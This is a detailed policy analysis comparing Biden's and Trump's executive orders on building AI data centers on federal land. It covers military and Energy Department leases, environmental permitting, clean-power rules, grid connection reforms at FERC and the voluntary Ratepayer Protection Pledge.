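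Together the two sites cover almost 2,600 acres, compared with the 189 acres the Energy Department leased at Portsmouth. The Army expected Fort Bliss to begin operating in fiscal 2027 (October 2026 through September 2027) and Dugway two years later. If Carlyle meets that schedule, Fort Bliss will open before any of the Energy Department's sites and before the end of 2027, when Biden had wanted his sites at full capacity. But the Army's target is only for initial operation, which could mean a small part of the campus.

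Power supply could delay even that. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* described a 2.5 to 3 gigawatt project at Fort Bliss with its own power plant, and a 1 gigawatt project at Dugway. The Army hoped to open the Fort Bliss site in the fiscal year starting in October 2026. In late April, however, the local utility, El Paso Electric, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the Army was still reviewing where the power would come from and whether the data center would connect to the regional grid. The Army had made no formal request for service.

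Water is also a problem in El Paso. The city's water utility said in April that it had only recently joined the discussions and had just preliminary information. Pentagon contracting documents rated the area's water risk extremely high, according to 李. Army official John Oliver said the Army was encouraging Carlyle to study new wells for El Paso's desalination plant, which could produce more water than the data center used.

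Reports of the investment differ. Bisnow gives $4 billion for the two projects together, and 李 gives about $2 billion for each. Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026) says only that each would cost billions. At Paducah, the Energy Department expects a 1.8-gigawatt campus to attract more than $100 billion. At a similar price per gigawatt, $2 billion could not pay for a complete 3-gigawatt data center, so it probably covers a first phase, or the buildings without most of the chips.

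The Army is to receive a share of each data center's computing power. The Washington Times (2026) reported that it would use this share for AI-driven weapons systems and for software that helps commanders make decisions. The Army's announcement does not include the size or value of the share, so it is hard to judge whether the Army is getting a good price. 李 reported that the developers would pay nothing for the land, but section 2667 requires payment of at least fair market value, so it is more accurate to say that they would pay in computing power.

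Biden also wanted the military to benefit from the AI built on its land. His leases would have required developers to offer the government access to their models for national security work, at market rates or better. The Army's share of computing power gives it machines to run models on, but no right to use any company's models. The change fits the tenants, since Carlyle and CyrusOne finance and build data centers but do not develop frontier AI, and the Army named no AI company that would use either site.

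### The Army puts power first

The Army had also offered Fort Hood in Texas and Fort Bragg in North Carolina in January, but in March it announced no developer for either. It offered both again on November 19, 2026, along with seven other bases, on terms that made electricity the main purpose.

J News Network's *Army offers land at nine bases for power plants and data centers* (2026) reported that companies could propose a power plant with or without a data center, but that the Army would not consider a data center alone. The Army's January notice had asked for data centers and had not required a power plant. Bids under the new offer are due on January 18, 2027. Cook's *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (2026) reported that the 25-year leases, which the Army might extend, would be half as long as those it offered in January.

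Each power project must be able to restore electricity to its base within an hour of a grid failure and supply it for at least 14 days. The need for backup power partly explains why the Army changed its terms. Cook describes new Pentagon rules that will require most bases to be able to operate for at least three months without outside supplies. A company that sells most of its power to a data center or the grid could pay for a plant that the Army would otherwise have to fund.

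The Army had already started the Strategic Capital Initiative in February 2026 to seek private money for its bases, factories and supply chains. It lists independent power grids as one area for investment and data centers on spare land as part of another. In June, it announced a competition for commercial power plants alone (*Army launches tranche II of Strategic Capital Initiatives focused on energy resilience*, 2026). ExecutiveGov reported that leases under that competition would typically begin with a 50-year term. The November offer combined power and data centers in one competition.

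The Army's first choice was hardened, physically isolated data centers that meet the intelligence agencies' standards for Top Secret work. Its second choice was large data centers for AI and other demanding computing, with a target that the whole building use no more than 1.15 times as much electricity as its computers. Projects would have to replace at least as much water as they consumed and avoid drawing on aquifers.

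Biden had put frontier AI training at the center of his plan for military land. By November 2026, the Army was putting its own power supply and secret work ahead of large AI data centers. Officials who believed that AGI was a few years away and that the country urgently needed more places to train it would probably not have chosen that ranking. But the Army leases land to serve its own needs, so its preferences are weak evidence of what White House officials believed.

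### Interior Department land

The Interior Department's Bureau of Land Management controls far more land than the military, mostly in the West. In Order 14141, Biden gave the bureau until March 15, 2025 to find sites on this land where companies could build clean power plants for data centers. The data centers themselves were to go on Defense and Energy Department land. Where feasible, the power plant sites were to have enough room to generate all the electricity that each data center site needed.

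Biden wanted the bureau to favor land where a power project already had a grid connection agreement, land it had already set aside for solar power, and land near transmission lines with at least a gigawatt of spare capacity. By the end of March, Interior was to publish the sites it had cleared. Companies would receive rights of way, which permit them to use public land for a particular purpose.

He also asked the department to designate at least five "Priority Geothermal Zones" by March 15, if possible. Geothermal plants generate electricity from underground heat and can run day and night, which suits data centers. A separate program, due by mid-July, would help companies develop geothermal projects on public land, including land already leased to others for oil and gas. All these dates fell after Trump's inauguration, so any results depended on his officials.

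Trump removed the division between land for data centers and land for their power. Section 9(a) of Order 14318 directs the Interior and Energy Departments to offer sites to the sponsors of large data centers, or of the power plants, transmission lines and factories that supply them. Interior land can therefore be used for data centers as well as for their power. The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment as eligible, along with other power sources that can run on demand. It does not list wind turbines or solar panels. Geothermal power remained part of the policy, but without Biden's zones or deadlines.

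The Energy and Interior departments are to consult industry about the sites and the Commerce Department about which companies should receive them. Trump gave neither department a deadline, and he did not require them to hold competitions, though he required the military to. The Energy Department held competitions at most of its sites anyway, and Interior could do the same.

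## Environmental review and permits

Biden and Trump used the same four tools to speed up permits for data centers: exemptions from environmental study, coordinated timetables, general water permits, and single reviews that cover many projects. Biden used most of them for federal sites. Trump extended them to private land, told the Environmental Protection Agency to change its rules, and dropped several of Biden's protections for nearby communities. By December 2026, some developers had saved time on permits, but mostly because of a 2023 Supreme Court ruling that predates both presidents' orders. No data center had clearly opened sooner because of either order.

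### Four laws and where they cause delay

A data center on federal land usually has to satisfy four environmental laws. The first, NEPA, applies because of the lease. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Adoption of a United States Coast Guard Categorical Exclusion* (2026) describes three levels of NEPA review. An environmental impact statement is a detailed study of a project that would significantly affect the environment. An environmental assessment is a shorter document in which the agency either finds no significant impact or decides it needs the full statement. A categorical exclusion covers a class of actions that an agency has found normally harmless, and a project in that class needs neither document.

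Under NEPA, an agency can approve a harmful project, but it must study the harm first. If the study is poor, the agency can lose in court and have to redo it, so officials have tended to write long studies. Developers therefore care a great deal about qualifying for an exclusion.

The Clean Air Act applies to data centers because they have backup diesel generators and, increasingly, their own gas turbines. Under the act's New Source Review program, a developer needs an air permit before starting construction, usually from a state or local agency that applies federal rules. "Major" sources of pollution face stricter controls than "minor" ones. Permit delays can leave a site idle even after the developer has the land and the money.

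Under the Clean Water Act, a developer who wants to fill in a protected stream or wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. A nationwide permit approves a whole class of low-impact work in advance, so a project that meets its limits avoids the longer review for an individual permit. Working out which waters the law protected could also take "an incredibly long time", according to Wayne D'Angelo, a lawyer quoted in *The ‘time-consuming’ permits dozens of data centers are skipping* (Willson, 2026).

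The Endangered Species Act requires the agency that leases the land or issues a permit to consult federal wildlife officials when a project may affect protected species. The agency must make sure that the project is unlikely to jeopardize a species or destroy its critical habitat.

Faster permits help only if the permit is what is delaying the project, and developers are often waiting for electricity. New grid connections in crowded areas commonly take four to seven years, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory research reported in *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026).

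### The tools in both orders

| Tool | Biden's Order 14141 | Trump's Order 14318 |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusions | Section 9(b): propose new ones for federal sites within 120 days, then consider public comments | Section 5: list existing ones within 10 days and create new ones for large projects on any land |
| FAST-41 | Section 9(h): explain the program to developers of clean energy for federal sites | Section 6: publish timetables for large data centers and move them toward full coverage |
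| Nationwide water permits | Section 9(i): list the useful ones within 180 days, then create new ones as appropriate | Section 8(b): decide within 180 days whether data centers need their own |
| Reviews covering many projects | Section 7(b): one NEPA review of the effects of AI data centers | Section 8(a): one endangered species consultation on ten years of common construction work |

Both presidents wanted agencies to use each other's categorical exclusions, which Congress had allowed since 2023. Biden told agencies to consider public comments before creating new exclusions, while Trump let each agency create them on "any sufficient basis", as it saw fit.

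Under the FAST-41 program, the Permitting Council coordinates permits and publishes their timetables without relaxing environmental standards. In section 9(h) of his order, Biden asked the council only to tell developers of clean energy projects about the program by July 31, 2025. Under section 7(a), the council could also coordinate permits for data centers on federal sites that qualified. Trump went further by letting the council's director publish a schedule for a large data center within 30 days of hearing about it from an agency, and by telling the council to consider other ways of admitting projects that did not meet the usual criteria.

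Biden's and Trump's instructions on water permits are nearly the same. Biden's applied to data centers anywhere in the country, although he focused mainly on federal land.

Biden and Trump each called for a single broad review, but under different laws. Biden wanted the NEPA review of each site to build on the Defense Department's broad study. He kept endangered species consultations site by site, with a goal of finishing each in 90 days. Trump asked for one broad consultation on endangered species and left out the broad NEPA study.

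All four tools already existed in law when Biden signed his order. A White House that asked agency lawyers how to speed up construction would probably have received much the same list. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that Trump's staff worked from Biden's text.

### What Trump added

The most important addition is coverage of projects on private land, where most US data centers stand, so this part of the order could affect many more projects than the leasing program. A project below the order's thresholds for power use and cost can still qualify if it protects national security.

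In section 7(a) of his order, Trump told EPA to develop or modify regulations under the Clean Air Act, the Clean Water Act and other pollution laws to speed up permits. He also told EPA to identify contaminated industrial land that developers could reuse. In section 7(c) of his own order, Biden had given EPA the more modest job of helping state and local officials understand data centers and advising developers on getting air permits under the existing rules.

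The third addition, Section 5(c) of Order 14318, directs agencies not to treat a loan, grant or tax incentive as a major federal action under NEPA if they lack substantial control over how the recipient uses it. Agencies are to presume they lack such control when federal aid makes up less than half of a project's total cost.

Suppose a developer plans a $2 billion data center on private land and borrows $800 million from a federal agency. The loan is 40% of the total cost, so the agency can presume that it does not control the project and can make the loan without a NEPA review. The presumption would not apply to a loan of $1 billion, exactly half the cost. The agency would have to judge how much control the loan gave it, and could still decide that NEPA did not apply.

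The presumption covers only the aid. If the same data center stood on leased Energy Department land, the lease would still be subject to NEPA, and so would an individual wetlands permit from the Army Corps. The presumption may also be open to challenge, because the statute that Trump cites makes the exemption depend on an agency's control over the aid and sets no percentage. A court could find that an agency that lent 40% of a project's cost and had a say in its design had enough control to require a review.

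### What Trump dropped

Order 14318 has no counterpart to several parts of Biden's order that dealt with the people living near a data center:

- **Public participation.** Section 5(e) told the White House budget office to recommend good ways of involving the public, which the Defense and Energy Departments were to adopt where feasible.
- **Tribal consultation.** Section 4(k) required agencies to consult affected tribes about sites, and section 7(e) set a 30-day deadline for starting consultations once a developer had won.
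- **Air quality.** Besides its limit on cancer risk, section 4(a)(v) steered agencies away from areas at risk of persistently failing national air standards. Under section 7(c)(iii), EPA was to take steps to ensure that developers kept to their air permits and that compliance information was public.
- **Reporting.** Section 9(j) called for draft rules under which data centers would report water use, waste heat, and the greenhouse gases from making their materials and equipment.

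Some of these losses are smaller than they look. Agencies must still consult tribes under older directives, including one from 2000 that Biden's order cites. The order called only for a draft of the reporting rules for public comment, due in March 2025, after Trump took office. The air-quality criteria were preferences that agencies could set aside. But Trump's order did not replace any of these provisions, and EPA has since proposed to reduce public participation further.

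### NEPA after the Seven County ruling

NEPA rules were already changing when Trump signed Order 14318, on data centers. After his first-day energy order, the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the government-wide NEPA regulations, and agencies began writing their own. The U.S. Army's *Army and Corps of Engineers publish implementing procedures* (2025) announced new procedures on July 1, three weeks before the data center order.

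The Army based its changes partly on *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a May 2025 Supreme Court decision about a planned railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. A lower court had faulted the federal rail regulator for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining that the line might cause. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place, and that courts should defer substantially to agencies about how much to study.

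After the ruling, an agency leasing land for a data center has a stronger argument for leaving the effects of a separate gas plant out of its environmental review. That could matter at Paducah, where the developers may put their power plants on other land. A court might still treat the plant and the data center as one project if neither would be built without the other.

The Energy Department has added exclusions that data center developers might use. In July 2026 it adopted one from the Coast Guard for construction on previously developed or disturbed land. The project must comply with local zoning, must not substantially increase the number of vehicles, and must match the scale of nearby buildings. The department's examples include battery factories and new facilities next to power plants, but not data centers. A gigawatt campus might be too large to qualify in most places, though it would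 have a better chance beside the huge buildings of a former uranium plant.

In February 2026, the Department of Energy created a categorical exclusion for advanced nuclear reactors that covers everything from siting to decommissioning (*Notice of New Categorical Exclusion for Advanced Nuclear Reactors*, 2026). The exclusion could help later phases of some sites.

### Water permits

The Army Corps published a new set of nationwide permits on January 8, 2026, within the 180 days Trump had allowed for his review. One, permit 39, covers commercial buildings and now lists data centers, "to include, for example, artificial intelligence and machine learning facilities", according to the law firm Schwabe.

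The new wording changed very little. Data centers already qualified for permit 39 if they stayed within its limits, and the Corps did not change those limits, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The Corps added the words after members of the public suggested them. It would have had to issue new permits under any president, because the old ones were due to expire in March 2026. By May, lobbyists for AI data centers were urging the administration to expand the streamlined permits (Willson (2026), in *Energy, AI groups call for expanding streamlined water permits*).

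In 2020 a federal court in Montana ruled that the Corps had violated the Endangered Species Act by reissuing its pipeline permit without consulting wildlife officials. The Corps skipped that consultation again in 2026, which leaves the new permits open to the same challenge, according to Mondaq. Environmental groups sued in July over the pipeline permit, but not over the data center permit (Center for Biological Diversity's *Army Corps Sued Again For Failing to Protect Waterways* (2026)).

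The Supreme Court has saved developers more time than the Army Corps has, by sharply reducing the number of streams and wetlands that the Clean Water Act protects in a 2023 ruling. Willson reviewed Corps documents and permit records and found at least 26 data centers under construction in sensitive streams and wetlands with streamlined permits. Dozens more had no wetlands permit. In August 2025, an Amazon-backed project near Canton, Ohio, received the only federal permit it needed, and the public had no chance to comment.

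In 2025 Trump's EPA built on the ruling by telling its field staff to read the law even more narrowly. The developers of a 600-acre site in Milam County, Texas, linked to the Stargate venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, then withdrew their permit request because the wetlands there were no longer under federal control. A $6 billion project in Arkansas also moved faster after the wetlands policy changed, according to Cline's *Inside the federal push for a $6 billion data center* (2026). A further EPA proposal could cut months from projects near wetlands, though state rules would still apply (Bisnow's *EPA Rule Change Speeds Up Wetland Projects* (2026)).

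### Air permits

EPA has done the most to carry out the new parts of Order 14318. In September 2025 it issued guidance that lets developers build a building's foundations, steel frame and outer walls before they have an air permit. They still cannot install generators or turbines, their foundations, or related piping. The law firm Jackson Walker's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers* estimated that this could save months.

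In May 2026, EPA (2026) proposed writing the change into its regulations. The proposal appears to go beyond the guidance, since it would also allow some cement pads, wiring and piping before a permit is issued. EPA had planned to finish the rule by September 2026, but early that month it was still a proposal. In the meantime, developers who rely on the guidance risk having a court reject it.

EPA has also eased the rules for on-site power. Its January 2026 rule reduced permit obligations for some temporary gas turbines, according to Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). In July, EPA (2026) issued guidance that its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulfur dioxide and nitrogen oxide emissions, does not cover power plants with no connection to the public grid.

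Another proposal would end the federal minimum requirements for public participation in permits for minor sources and leave the matter to states and localities. *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (Harder, 2026) describes a Texas permit that limits a developer's nitrogen oxide emissions to 49.97 tons a year, just below the local 50-ton threshold for a major source. Environmental groups have threatened to sue and say that companies are dividing or limiting projects to qualify as minor. EPA says its changes speed up permits without weakening environmental protection.

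### FAST-41 listings and the 2026 permitting law

The first data center entered FAST-41 in April 2026, more than eight months after Trump's order. It is an expansion of the data center company QTS's campus near Richmond, Virginia (Broadband Breakfast's *First Data Center Project Enters Federal 'FAST' Permitting Program* (2026)). The Permitting Council has since admitted SB Energy's Portsmouth campus. The Army Corps leads the federal permitting for both.

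Congress then put some of the same tools into law in the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. The act's text, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), has sections on borrowing exclusions, reviewing many projects together and limiting lawsuits over FAST-41 projects. The act also cuts the time for suing over energy projects from five years to 150 days, according to Inquisitr's *Trump permitting law cuts window to sue over energy projects* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the bill, though it deeply divided Democrats. A future president could not revoke the act by order, as Trump revoked Biden's order.

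The act will probably do more for power lines than for data centers, because states and localities keep most of their authority to block construction (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026, *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*). Local opposition helped block or delay at least 106 data centers in the first half of 2026, and in November voters passed more than 40 local measures to pause or restrict construction.

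### Whether any data center opened sooner

The best evidence of time saved comes from Texas, Ohio and Arkansas, where developers avoided or shortened a wetlands review. All three cases are about permits, and none shows that a data center opened earlier as a result. The time savings also came more from the 2023 ruling and EPA's interpretation of it than from the tools that the two orders share.

None of the new data centers on Energy Department or military land has opened. If a project must wait five years for a grid connection, saving a year on a wetlands permit may not change its opening date. Developers who generate their own power can avoid that wait, so EPA's changes to air permits could matter more to them, but most of those changes were less than a year old in December 2026, and some were still proposals.

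## Power supply and who pays for it

Biden and Trump differed more over electricity than over land or permits. Under Order 14141, a data center on federal land would have needed new clean power to cover its use in every hour of the day. Trump dropped that rule and favored gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants. But both presidents wanted faster grid connections and wanted developers rather than households to bear the cost. Biden included that principle in lease terms, but no developer ever signed them. By July 2026, at least 187 companies had signed Trump's nonbinding pledge to the same effect.

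### Matching clean power hour by hour

Section 4(h)(ii) of Biden's order required developers of data centers on federal sites to have procured enough new clean generation to meet each data center's planned needs by the time it was running. The power had to be "deliverable to the data center" and match the timing of its use "on an hourly basis". This rule, known as hourly matching, is stricter than the yearly totals many companies use to claim that they run on clean power. A company that buys as much clean power over a year as it uses may still rely on coal and gas plants every night.

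Each part of the rule ruled out a cheaper option. The power had to be new, so a developer could not contract with an existing wind farm and leave the farm's former customers to find electricity elsewhere. It also had to be deliverable, so a solar farm in Arizona could not count toward a data center in Ohio. The plants also needed "capacity value", meaning the grid could rely on them when electricity was scarce. Biden did not define "new", so officials would have had to decide whether, for example, a reopened reactor qualified.

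Suppose a data center draws a steady 1 gigawatt, or 8,760 gigawatt-hours over a year. Its developer builds a 4-gigawatt solar plant whose output averages a quarter of its maximum, a plausible figure for a sunny site. The plant also generates 8,760 gigawatt-hours a year, so on a yearly count the data center runs entirely on solar power. An average day, simplified to ten hours of steady sunshine, looks different:

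| Gigawatt-hours | Day (10 hours) | Night (14 hours) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center's use | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Solar plant's output | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Use that solar power covers in the same hours | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The solar plant covers only about 42% of the data center's use when counted by the hour. The developer sells 14 gigawatt-hours during the day and buys 14 from the grid after dark, quite possibly from gas plants. To pass Biden's test, the developer could add batteries that can supply 1 gigawatt for 14 hours, plus extra panels to make up for battery losses and short winter days. It could also add wind power, or build a reactor or geothermal plant that runs around the clock.

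The rule was hard to reconcile with Biden's own timetable. He wanted the data centers at full capacity by the end of 2027, but his order's target for new nuclear power to serve them was the end of 2035, so the first projects would probably have depended on solar, wind and batteries. Officials had to put the rule into leases only to the extent that it was consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. An energy secretary who thought the rule was making the country lose its lead in AI could therefore have relaxed it.

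### What counted as clean energy

Biden's definition of clean energy included more than renewables. It covered sources that emit little or no carbon dioxide while operating, including solar, wind, hydroelectric, geothermal and nuclear plants. Gas and coal plants also counted if they captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide over the year and stored it permanently.

The 90% figure was a yearly average, so a plant could capture less on some days if it captured more on others. The definition also counted only carbon dioxide from the plant's operation, which left out methane leaks from gas wells and pipelines. A developer with gas and a place to store carbon underground could therefore have met Biden's rule without any solar or wind power. The definition did exclude gas plants with no capture equipment.

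### Trump's "dispatchable baseload" sources

Trump's Order 14318 has no clean-power rule. It offers faster permits and other help to large projects that supply data centers, including those that involve gas turbines or equipment for coal, nuclear or geothermal power. The list in the Federal Register ends with "any other dispatchable baseload energy sources" and names neither wind nor solar.

Trump did not define that phrase. Engineers call a power plant dispatchable if its operators can raise or lower its output on demand, and baseload if it runs almost constantly. Some plants fit only one of these terms. Reactors usually run at a constant output, while some gas turbines start quickly but run only when demand peaks. Since Trump's list includes both kinds of equipment, the phrase probably means plants that can run in any weather. A solar farm with enough batteries to last the night might qualify,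 but its developer would have to persuade an agency that it does.

The list does not restrict which power sources a data center may use. A data center that adds more than 100 megawatts of load can qualify for help under the order even if it runs entirely on solar power. It is less clear whether the solar farm supplying it can qualify, and the farm's developer also faces Trump's wider opposition to wind and solar.

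Data centers use a great deal of electricity at night, and both Biden's hourly rule and Trump's list respond to that demand. Biden would have required developers to meet it from clean sources, even at a higher cost, while Trump lets them use whichever plant they can get.

### The power plants at Paducah and Portsmouth

The planned Paducah campus shows how much of Biden's rule a project under Trump would meet. According to the Department of Energy, NextEra plans to build 2 gigawatts of gas plants and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries at or near the site for the 1.8-gigawatt campus. It also plans to upgrade existing transmission lines.

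The project would meet most of Biden's criteria. The gas plants would be new, close enough to deliver their power, and able to run day and night. But they would not be clean under his definition unless they captured their carbon, and the department's announcement does not mention carbon capture. The batteries do not change this, because they only store electricity and would presumably charge from the gas plants or the regional grid.

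The department expects the project to generate and store more electricity than the campus needs, and the surplus to help reduce other customers' costs. The surplus may be smaller than the headline figures suggest. The gas plants could generate at most 0.2 gigawatts more than the campus's full load, a margin of about 11%, and they will sometimes be down for maintenance. The department also did not announce how many hours the batteries could run at full power. But *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky* (Tamborrino, 2026) gives the campus's computing capacity as about 1.2 gigawatts. If cooling and other equipment rarely needed the remaining 0.6 gigawatts of the full load, the surplus would be larger.

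The Kentucky Public Service Commission still has to approve the agreement to supply the campus with power. State regulators can therefore affect who pays for electricity even when the data center is on federal land.

Portsmouth will also rely on new gas plants, although its first data centers are to run mostly on the existing grid. Neither plan, as announced, would have satisfied Biden's rule. But that rule applied only to federal sites, so the same companies could have built gas plants on private land instead. A strict clean-power rule might therefore have left the government with fewer bidders and made little difference to emissions.

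### Nuclear power, geothermal power and the grid

Biden and Trump agreed on some power sources, including nuclear. Biden asked the Defense and Energy Departments for a joint list of the ten best sites for reactors to serve AI data centers, due in mid-July 2025, and for plans to develop them by January 2026. Trump's support for nuclear power includes the equipment list in his order, the new NEPA exclusion for advanced reactors and the preferences in the Idaho competition.

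Biden favored nuclear and geothermal plants because they emit almost no carbon dioxide, while Trump favors them because they run around the clock. Support for them could therefore continue under Trump without agreement on climate policy.

Both presidents also wanted quicker connections to the grid. Biden told the Energy Department to start collecting information from grid operators on spare connection capacity within 60 days. Within 120 days, it had to list underused connection points that could serve the federal sites. One idea was to build new clean plants beside old fossil fuel plants and share their connections, which could avoid part of the wait for a new connection. The department also had to ask utilities and developers by mid-April 2025 how grid operators handle requests from large users, and publish a report by January 2026.

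These steps would have produced information and advice, and perhaps some money to help grid operators adopt better software, but they would not have changed the rules for connecting a data center. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, has more power to change those rules. FERC is an independent regulator, and Biden's order excluded independent regulators from its definition of "agency".

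### The request to FERC

On October 23, 2025, Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting "large loads", meaning users that need more than 20 megawatts. He used a power in the Energy Department's founding statute that Biden's energy secretary could also have used. Wright asked for an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, an early step in which an agency asks questions before it drafts a rule.

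FERC then invited comments on Wright's main ideas. Before connecting a large user, a grid operator studies whether the lines and power plants can serve it safely. One idea was to complete these studies faster, perhaps within 60 days, for large users that agree to cut their consumption when the grid is under strain, because they may need fewer upgrades. Another was to make large users pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need, possibly with credits that would return the money over time.

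Wright's request raised a dispute over federal authority. States regulate retail electricity sales and have long treated data centers as retail customers, much like factories. Wright argued that connecting to the high-voltage grid is part of transmission service, which FERC regulates, and that FERC already sets the terms on which power plants connect. Many people expected FERC to respond by proposing a national rule, according to *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (Wilson and Li, 2026).

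On June 18, 2026, FERC instead sent separate orders to the six regional grid operators it regulates. Together with their members, they serve nearly two-thirds of the country's electricity load. Each had 60 days to justify its existing rules for large users or propose new ones. FERC raised the threshold to 50 megawatts and described what it wanted to see:

- studies that take 60 to 90 days, with rising financial commitments to discourage developers from requesting connections they may never use;
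- joint studies of a large user and the new power plant that will serve it;
- temporary service, when power is available, for users waiting for grid upgrades;
- standard contracts that commit large users, or the utilities that serve them, to pay a minimum amount toward upgrades.

The contracts protect households and other customers from the risk of paying for unneeded power lines if a data center never opens or uses less power than its developer forecast.

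The orders did not themselves change any grid operator's terms of service or prescribe rules that it had to adopt, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Energy Regulator Staves Off Critique in New Data Center Orders* (2026) thought this restraint would protect FERC, for now, from lawsuits over the reach of its authority. But it left much of the work to the grid operators. FERC commissioner David LaCerte said that if they failed to address the problems, FERC would dictate the solutions, according to Howland's *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (2026).

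By mid-November, five grid operators had filed their reforms (Patel, 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM, the largest, operates in 13 states from Virginia to Illinois. It proposed to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators focused on flexible users, rules for data centers that bring their own power, and making costs more transparent.

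More than a year after Wright's request, FERC does not appear to have ruled on these filings, so they are unlikely to have helped any data center connect sooner. But Wright went further than Biden, whose order had asked mainly for studies and advice. Wright pressed FERC for new rules that would apply well beyond federal land.

### From lease terms to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge

Section 4(h)(iii) of Biden's order required developers to pay every cost, including costs that grid operators and other outside parties incurred, such as the cost of new transmission lines. Officials choosing among developers were also to consider each developer's plans for keeping other customers' bills from rising. The Energy Department was to help state regulators design suitable rates and to report on data centers' effect on electricity prices, with the report due ten days before Trump revoked the order.

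Trump's replacement order did not address household bills, but he took up the subject in his State of the Union address on February 24, 2026. On March 4, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle signed the resulting *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (White House, 2026). They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the new power they need, pay for grid upgrades, and pay for power and equipment built for them "whether they use the electricity or not". They also promised to hire locally and, where possible, to make their backup generators available during shortages.

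The promise to pay for unused power addresses a risk to a utility's other customers. The utility may spend decades recovering the cost of a plant it built for one data center. If the data center closes after five years, those customers may have to cover the remaining cost.

| | Lease terms in Order 14141 | Ratepayer Protection Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Data centers on Defense and Energy Department land | Signers' data centers on any land |
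| Power supply | New, clean, deliverable and matched by the hour | New or "otherwise additive", from any source |
| Grid upgrades | Developer pays | Company pays |
| Power that goes unused | No specific term | Company pays |
| Legal force | Binding once in a signed lease | Voluntary |
| Take-up | No leases before Trump revoked the order | Seven companies in March 2026; at least 187 by late July |

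The Pledge kept more of Biden's approach than its wording might suggest. Companies again have to add new power instead of taking it from other customers, and pay for grid upgrades. Trump removed the conditions that served climate policy and extended the rest to private land, but he gave up the legal force that a lease would have provided.

On July 23, 2026, Trump announced that governors, utilities and data center developers had joined the Pledge. The EPA (2026) claimed that it would now cover 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*, described the Pledge as nonbinding and reported that its signers included 23 governors, all Republicans, and 55 utilities.

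### How anyone could enforce the Pledge

On the day of the first signing, Trump issued a proclamation, published on GovInfo, stating that AI companies "must pay for the full cost" of their energy and infrastructure. But a proclamation cannot by itself turn a voluntary promise into a contract that a household could enforce. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, said the companies were making themselves accountable to the president and the American people, which describes political pressure more than a legal duty.

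Supporters see the lack of compulsion as an advantage. In the White House's *President Trump Secures Historic Commitment to Keep Electricity Costs Down* (2026), Juan Londoño of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance welcomed companies' freedom to choose between building generation, paying for grid upgrades and negotiating rates with utilities. *Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is No Substitute for Real Accountability* (2026), from the climate campaign group Evergreen Action, objected that companies would face no consequences for breaking the promise. Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that companies that had signed the Pledge were opposing state legislation to make them keep it. This opposition suggests that the companies would rather not have a regulator enforce the Pledge, although opposing a bill does not break it.

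States may provide the enforcement that the Pledge lacks. Signers agree to negotiate separate rates with utilities and state governments, and a rate becomes binding once state regulators approve it. Dozens of state legislatures and utility commissions had already moved to make data centers pay such costs. On September 16, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to limit cost shifts to other customers. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the bill would "largely reinforce" what states were already doing and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the midterm elections.

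A company could pay for its own wires and still raise its neighbors' bills, as PJM's experience shows. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available in future years. As is normal in such a market, the price rises for every customer when expected demand grows faster than supply. The Citizens Utility Board, an Illinois consumer group, blames data centers for $29.4 billion of the cost of recent auctions (Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). The group campaigns for lower bills, so others might calculate the share differently.

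In January 2026, governors in the region and Trump administration officials agreed on principles for bringing more than $15 billion of new power plants into PJM's market. Data centers would pay for plants built on their behalf whether or not they used the power. By July, the White House was complaining that PJM had failed to carry out the principles.

PJM made its own proposal in August. Starting in June 2027, PJM would have cut power during shortages to new users of 50 megawatts or more that had not brought their own supply. Users could receive compensation for these cuts, but PJM pointed out that the Pledge obliged its signers to waive the money. PJM was trying to give the Pledge some practical effect in a regulated market.

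FERC rejected most of the plan in October. It found that the plan for cutting power intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). At about the same time, the Energy Department pressed PJM on costs in what *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026) called a rare filing. The department urged PJM to track whether data center projects were delayed, reduced or canceled, which would help PJM charge the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them.

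Trump has promised that household bills will fall because data centers will feed their surplus power into the grid. Boak and Daly reported that the consulting firm ICF expects growing electricity demand to raise monthly bills by 15 to 40% by 2030. Bills could fall where companies build more capacity than they use, but a company that builds its own gas plant still competes with other buyers for gas and turbines.

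### Federal loans and grants

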